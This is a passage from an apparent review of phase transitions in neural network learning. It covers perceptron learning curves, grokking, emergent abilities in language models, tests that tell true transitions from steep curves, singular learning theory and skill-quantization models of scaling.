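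The learning curve is smooth for λ up to about 1.94 and has a jump for larger λ. At λ = 3, a student with 3.2 examples per weight has an overlap of only 0.006 with the teacher and an error of 49.999 per cent. At 3.21 examples per weight, the overlap jumps to 0.97 and the error drops to 19 per cent. Rough alignment barely reduces the error because a roughly aligned student estimates the teacher's sum too imprecisely to determine which stripe an input falls in. Since the weights are continuous, the error doesn't drop to zero at the jump. It eventually falls as 0.625/α for every λ, as in the ordinary perceptron.

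Learning narrower stripes takes little extra data in principle. The student has to find the teacher's direction to within one stripe, which takes about log₂λ bits per weight, and each label supplies at most one bit. At λ = 5 the jump comes at 4.4 examples per weight. Similarly, doubling the number of hidden units in the parity machine delayed learning by about one example per weight.

Approximate message passing needs far more examples when the stripes are narrower. From a random start, it stays in the poor state until α reaches about 0.41·e^(λ²)/λ⁴, which is roughly 40 examples per weight at λ = 3 and nearly 50 million at λ = 5. The stripes that delay learning also increase the number of random labels the perceptron can store.

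Benatti and colleagues derived these values with the replica method, assuming replica symmetry, and used message passing to check the predicted overlaps. They regard a proof for their ±1 inputs and discontinuous output as an open problem.

### Gaussian inputs and a matching teacher

An obvious objection to these models is that their data are unrealistic. The inputs are mostly independent normal random numbers, and the labels come from a random network of the same type as the student. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and nobody knows what kind of network, if any, would generate the labels.

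There is a partial answer for the inputs. A hidden unit adds up many inputs, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is often close to normal whatever the distribution of each input. The learning curve should then depend only on the means and covariances of the inputs, so one can replace real inputs with normal ones that have the same covariance. This property is called Gaussian universality. Mathematicians have proved versions of it for several models, including networks whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights.

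Barbier and colleagues tested the idea on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels and labelled by a random tanh network. The measured error agreed with the theory for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, except when there were few examples. They attribute the discrepancy to a few directions in which the images vary far more than in others, which the theory doesn't account for. The result is encouraging for inputs with correlated pixels, but the test didn't involve recognising digits.

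Universality fails if a few terms dominate the sum, as in the perceptron that compares two binary numbers. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová point out that the existing universality results also fail once the number of examples grows faster than N, as it does for all the wide networks above that specialise. Products of pairs of inputs then matter, and a theory that replaces the network with a linear model misses them. Barbier and colleagues argue that one can still assume normal outputs if their covariance includes the nonlinear parts. Their simulations support this, but Maillard and colleagues had to conjecture a form of universality even for the network that squares its sums.

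None of this removes the assumption that the teacher and student match. Some mismatches have little effect. When Barbier and colleagues sampled students with normally distributed weights for a teacher with binary weights, the students stopped at the same plateau. But in the high-temperature theory of the binary perceptron, hiding more than about 7 per cent of the inputs from the student removes the jump. So whether a jump occurs, as well as where, can depend on details that nobody knows for a real task. Huang and Deng (2026) similarly write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that whether the change from lazy learning to specialised hidden units is sharp "is model dependent".

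## Sudden generalisation in trained networks (2022–2026)

Since 2022, researchers have reported many sudden improvements in networks trained by ordinary gradient methods, including language models. Few of these reports show a learning curve. Some plot performance against training time on a fixed set of examples, and others plot it against model size. The theory in the earlier sections mostly varies the number of examples per weight and assumes that training is complete.

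Training time and the number of examples are the same axis if a network sees each example only once. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports abrupt learning in this setting, with both training and test performance poor at first. But if training repeats the same examples, a jump shows only when the algorithm reached a solution, which the data may have determined from the start. Model size is even harder to relate to the theory. Doubling the number of weights without adding data halves the sample ratio α, which would move a binary perceptron further from perfect generalisation, whereas larger language models usually do better.

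### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to fill in the missing entries of a table, such as the table for division modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the other entries. When trained on half of the table, it got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all the entries right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

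"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" (2022) used settings chosen to emphasise the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose together. The paper measured how the delay depends on the amount of data, using a table of 14,400 entries for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to 99 per cent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

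Final accuracy was 100 per cent throughout this range, so the smaller training sets still contained enough information, and having less data only delayed generalisation. Power and colleagues describe this delay as growing exponentially. An exponential doesn't become infinite at any finite point, so these measurements don't locate a critical amount of data.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a power law to the delay before generalisation in 384 configurations of a simpler network on modular arithmetic. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times faster. Under this law, cutting the training data from 27 to 26 per cent of the table would lengthen the delay by about 8 per cent, far less than the 40 to 50 per cent that Power and colleagues measured. The two studies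 used different tasks and networks, but a single power law probably fails when data are scarce.

Grokking does not require transformers or arithmetic tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's *Omnigrok* (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. The paper traced the delay to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui's *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found grokking in linear regression, whose training loss has a single valley. So a long delay followed by rapid improvement does not by itself imply two competing states.

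### Hidden units that switch to the teacher

Calculations for some networks show two competing states. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) analysed a student with one hidden layer of units that have an S-shaped activation function. Its teacher outputs a weighted sum of the inputs plus a smaller cubic function of the same sum. Both of the student's layers learn by noisy gradient descent with weight decay, which continues until equilibrium.

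Two states compete within each hidden unit. In one, the unit's weights fluctuate around zero overlap with the teacher's weights, and in the other, they align with the teacher's weights in the same or the opposite direction. When there are few examples or much noise, all units are in the first state, and the student learns the linear part of the rule but hardly any of the cubic part. Past a critical point, some units align.

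Each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error, which makes the aligned state less favourable for the others. The two states therefore stay equally favourable over a range of noise levels while the share of aligned units grows. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water droplets forming in a vapour. As a result, the student's output starts to change at a definite point but, unlike the binary perceptron's, does not jump there.

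In a given network, the critical point depends only on the number of examples divided by the noise variance. For 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden units, the formula gives a critical noise variance of about 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks, which began to learn the cubic part at about that value. The change became sharper when they enlarged the network and the training set together. The distribution of overlaps across hidden units also approached the predicted one, including the rare units that had lined up.

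This is a good test of the threshold but not of the delay, because the theory describes equilibrium, with noise, data or width as the control parameter, and does not predict training times. Its main approximation also replaces the training set with an average over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that makes grokking striking, although Rubin and colleagues did observe that gap in separate runs with finite data. The calculation best explains why the network starts to learn the cubic part with 3,000 examples, when an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime would need about half a million.

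### Abilities that appear with scale

Research on language models brought the subject to a wider audience. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues called many of these jumps a mirage produced by the choice of metric. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its symbols are right. A model that gets each symbol right independently with probability 0.5 will answer correctly about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 0.8 per symbol, this rises to 11 per cent, and at 0.95 to 60 per cent. The score can therefore appear to jump even when symbol accuracy improves gradually.

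The objection holds for scores of this kind, but not for every case. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. This threshold is real, but it comes from what the network can represent and involves no competition between states.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised to the longer numbers and one that failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model of each size would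 probably see a jump, at a size that depended on the random seeds.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the score with a continuous loss, so they are not an artefact of the metric. They also found two clusters in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last layers 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5 per cent questions in the mixture, most copies couldn't answer in the right format. With 10 per cent, the copies formed two clusters, and with more than 20 per cent, every copy scored at least around the level of guessing. This experiment is closer to a learning curve than most of the evidence on emergence because it varies the amount of relevant data. However, the sudden improvement came mostly from learning the answer format, and little of it came from gaining knowledge.

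Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the Pythia language models through training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, but larger models made it earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

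The jump coincided with a change in the network's attention layers. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, and this restored most of the ability. They then built a task in which each output is the parity of three out of 16 input bits. A one-layer transformer learned it in a series of drops in the loss, one for each output whose bits it found. When they nudged the attention towards the right bits from the start, learning was smooth and almost immediate. The plateaus have the same cause as in the parity machine, since knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the parity of all three.

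### Telling a transition from a steep curve

No finite network has a true discontinuity, so steepness at one size proves little. Statistical mechanics suggests four better tests.

- **Sharpening:** the change should take up a narrower range of the control variable as the system grows, and it should settle at one place.
- **Coexistence:** near a first-order transition, identical runs should end in two distinct groups, with few in between.
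- **Hysteresis:** the result should depend on whether training approaches the threshold from the poor side or the good side.
- **Scaling:** the threshold should move as the theory predicts when the number of weights, the noise or the task changes.

A continuous transition would pass the first and last tests but show neither two groups nor hysteresis of this kind.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied such tests to modular addition. They used the modulus as the system size, with primes from 53 to 397, and kept a small transformer fixed. The control variable was the share of the addition table in the training set. They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few directions, and repeated every condition with 50 seeds.

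The change sharpened as the modulus grew. At a transition, one statistic should take the same value for every modulus, and its curves crossed at about 39 per cent of the table, or about 42 per cent in a second experiment with larger primes and finer steps. The variation between seeds also kept growing with the modulus, and a power law fitted this growth much better than a formula that levels off. Bi and colleagues concluded that a smooth change was unlikely. They found no sign that the seeds split into two groups, even at the largest moduli, although another statistic gave some indication of a first-order transition. They left the type of transition open.

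One weakness is that training stopped after at most 40,000 steps. Power and colleagues had found that smaller training sets need far more steps, so some networks just below the boundary might have generalised later, and the boundary may depend partly on how long training lasted. The experiments also varied only the size of the task, which leaves open what happens when the network grows with it.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives the clearest sign of hysteresis. In one partly successful run, a network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples of modular addition reached a test accuracy of around 70 per cent. Other networks first learned the whole addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. They forgot some of the rule, but their test accuracy fell to 70 per cent only when that part was as small as 800 to 1,000 examples. A network's accuracy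 can therefore depend on its training history as well as its data. However, accuracy after forgetting varied smoothly with the number of examples, whereas two sharply separated states would have produced a sudden drop. Slow training could also explain part of the difference, since the continued runs lasted 100,000 steps.

The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found resemble phase coexistence, but they occur over a wide range of model sizes, and nobody has shown that this range narrows in a large-system limit. Escape over a barrier would produce random timing like that seen in the Pythia models, but gradient descent can also stay on a flat plateau for a random time without any barrier.

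Physicists disagree about what kind of process grokking is. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, compared bursts of gradient activity in models of eight sizes and concluded that the network reaches a critical state, like those proposed for earthquakes. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises another proposal, which treats grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass. On that view, generalising solutions occupy far more of the weight space than memorising ones, but training takes a long time to reach them. In the binary perceptron, by contrast, poor students outnumber the single perfect one.

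*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a third mechanism. Its linear network can't memorise the training data. But when examples are scarce, training and test error still stay on a plateau until noise carries the network out of a metastable state, and then both fall abruptly. The paper suggests that the word grokking covers several unrelated mechanisms. That seems likely to me, since grokking can also occur in linear regression, and it would explain why the proposed theories contradict one another.

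### A free energy that changes with the sample size

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a second account of competing solutions. It keeps the network fixed while the number of training examples, P, grows. It assumes that the probability of a set of weights is proportional to a fixed prior multiplied by e^(−P·L), where L is the average training loss per example.

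1. Around a solution with loss L, only weights whose loss is within about 1/P of that value keep much of their probability.
2. The volume of these weights shrinks as P^(−λ). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and it is smaller if many changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same.
3. The total probability near the solution is therefore roughly e^(−P·L)·P^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

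F ≈ P·L + λ·ln P.

λ measures a solution's complexity. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, it is half the number of weights, but it is usually smaller in neural networks because many of their weights are redundant. With few examples, a simple solution with a poor fit can have the lowest free energy. As the number of examples P increases, the fit term grows with P and the complexity term only with ln P, so a more complex solution that fits better eventually has lower free energy.

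*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives values for a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. One solution places five features at the corners of a pentagon and omits the sixth, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687. Another places all six at the corners of a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. With these losses as L, the free energies are equal when 0.0205·P = 1.5·ln P, at about 450 examples. The terms left out of the formula could shift this number considerably.

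Singular learning theorists call such a switch a first-order transition, but in this network it would be gradual. By the same formula, the odds go from ten to one in favour of the pentagon at about 300 examples to ten to one in favour of the hexagon at about 580. The network has a small, fixed number of weights, so the switch is less abrupt than it would be in the thermodynamic limit.

The theory also covers memorising and generalising solutions. If both fit the training data about equally well, their free energies differ by approximately the difference in λ times ln P, which favours the simpler solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives λ exactly for shallow networks with squared activations. In its experiments, estimates of λ during training followed the onset of generalisation and correlated with how severe the grokking was. These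 results are consistent with the theory, but other explanations could also fit them, because other measures of complexity change too. Kataria, for instance, found that the overall size of the weights shrank steadily during the transition.

The larger difficulty is getting from sample size to training time. The formula gives the more probable solution at a given P, while most of the experiments follow one training run with P fixed. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of transformers into stages at the plateaus of λ, but acknowledges that the general connection between sample size and training time is not yet understood. λ is also difficult to estimate, as *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) points out. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the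 Regret Landscape* (2026) has since extended the formula to reinforcement learning, where it predicts a progression from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones.

### Smooth curves on real data

On most real tasks, more data brings gradual improvement. Viering and Loog report studies of translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition in which the error fell as a power of the number of examples. The exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, which means that doubling the data lowers the error by 5 to 22 per cent. They warn that many such studies didn't compare the power law with other formulas. They knew of few practical applications with a distinct plateau in the learning curve, though they also cite transitions on real data in an unsupervised method for finding the main directions of variation.

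Averaging over runs or using widely spaced training-set sizes could hide some jumps. Averaging hid jumps in the committee machines that Schwarze and Hertz trained.

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 265 data sets, mostly small tables of the kind found in business and medicine, with training sizes that increase in steps of only 9 per cent. Some neural networks improved suddenly with more data, and Yan and colleagues knew of no earlier examples on real-world data. Their main statistics do not count these transitions. However, a plateau followed by a drop in error would usually make a curve non-convex, and only about 10 per cent of curves on their carefully selected data sets were significantly non-convex, some of them because of error peaks. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range removed most of the odd shapes in the neural networks' curves,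 so some of the jumps may reflect poor preparation of the data.

#### Many small steps

A smooth learning curve can also be the sum of many sudden steps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns separate skills, each of them suddenly, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the k-th skill is needed for a share of examples proportional to 1/k^1.5, and that a network learns a skill after seeing a fixed number of relevant examples.

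With eight times as much data, it then learns four times as many skills, because 4^1.5 = 8. The loss from the skills it still lacks is proportional to one over the square root of the number learned, so this loss halves. The learning curve is a power law with exponent 1/3, even though it learns each skill suddenly. After 1,000 skills, the next one lowers the remaining loss by only about 0.05 per cent, too little to see on a plot.

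*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives such a curve from the training dynamics of a student and teacher network with many hidden units. The student learns each of the teacher's units at a sharply defined time, and if the units' strengths follow a power law, the total loss does too. Barbier and colleagues predicted a corresponding series of transitions as the amount of data, rather than training time, increases.

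The details are less settled for real models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model of Michaud and colleagues predicts well how loss depends on network size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. A power law in the total loss is also weak evidence that the curve hides sudden drops, since many gradual processes produce power laws.

Better evidence comes from splitting up the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. In both an arithmetic task and English text, they found groups with sudden improvements that the average loss had concealed, and many of the groups corresponded to recognisable skills. These breakthroughs occur over training time. Testing whether ordinary learning curves also contain them would require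 training separate models on many different amounts of data and splitting each model's loss in the same way.
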